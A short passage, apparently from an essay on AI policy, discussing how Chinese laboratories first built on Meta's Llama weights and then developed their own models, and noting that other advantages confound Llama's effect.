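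China is the clearest case of the skill itself spreading. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's Llama weights and design but soon stopped needing American models. Open release probably saved them time, but they also had many trained researchers, companies willing to pay for chips, and substantial government support. The statistics can't separate Llama's effect from that of these advantages, and few of the countries now renting Chinese models have all three.
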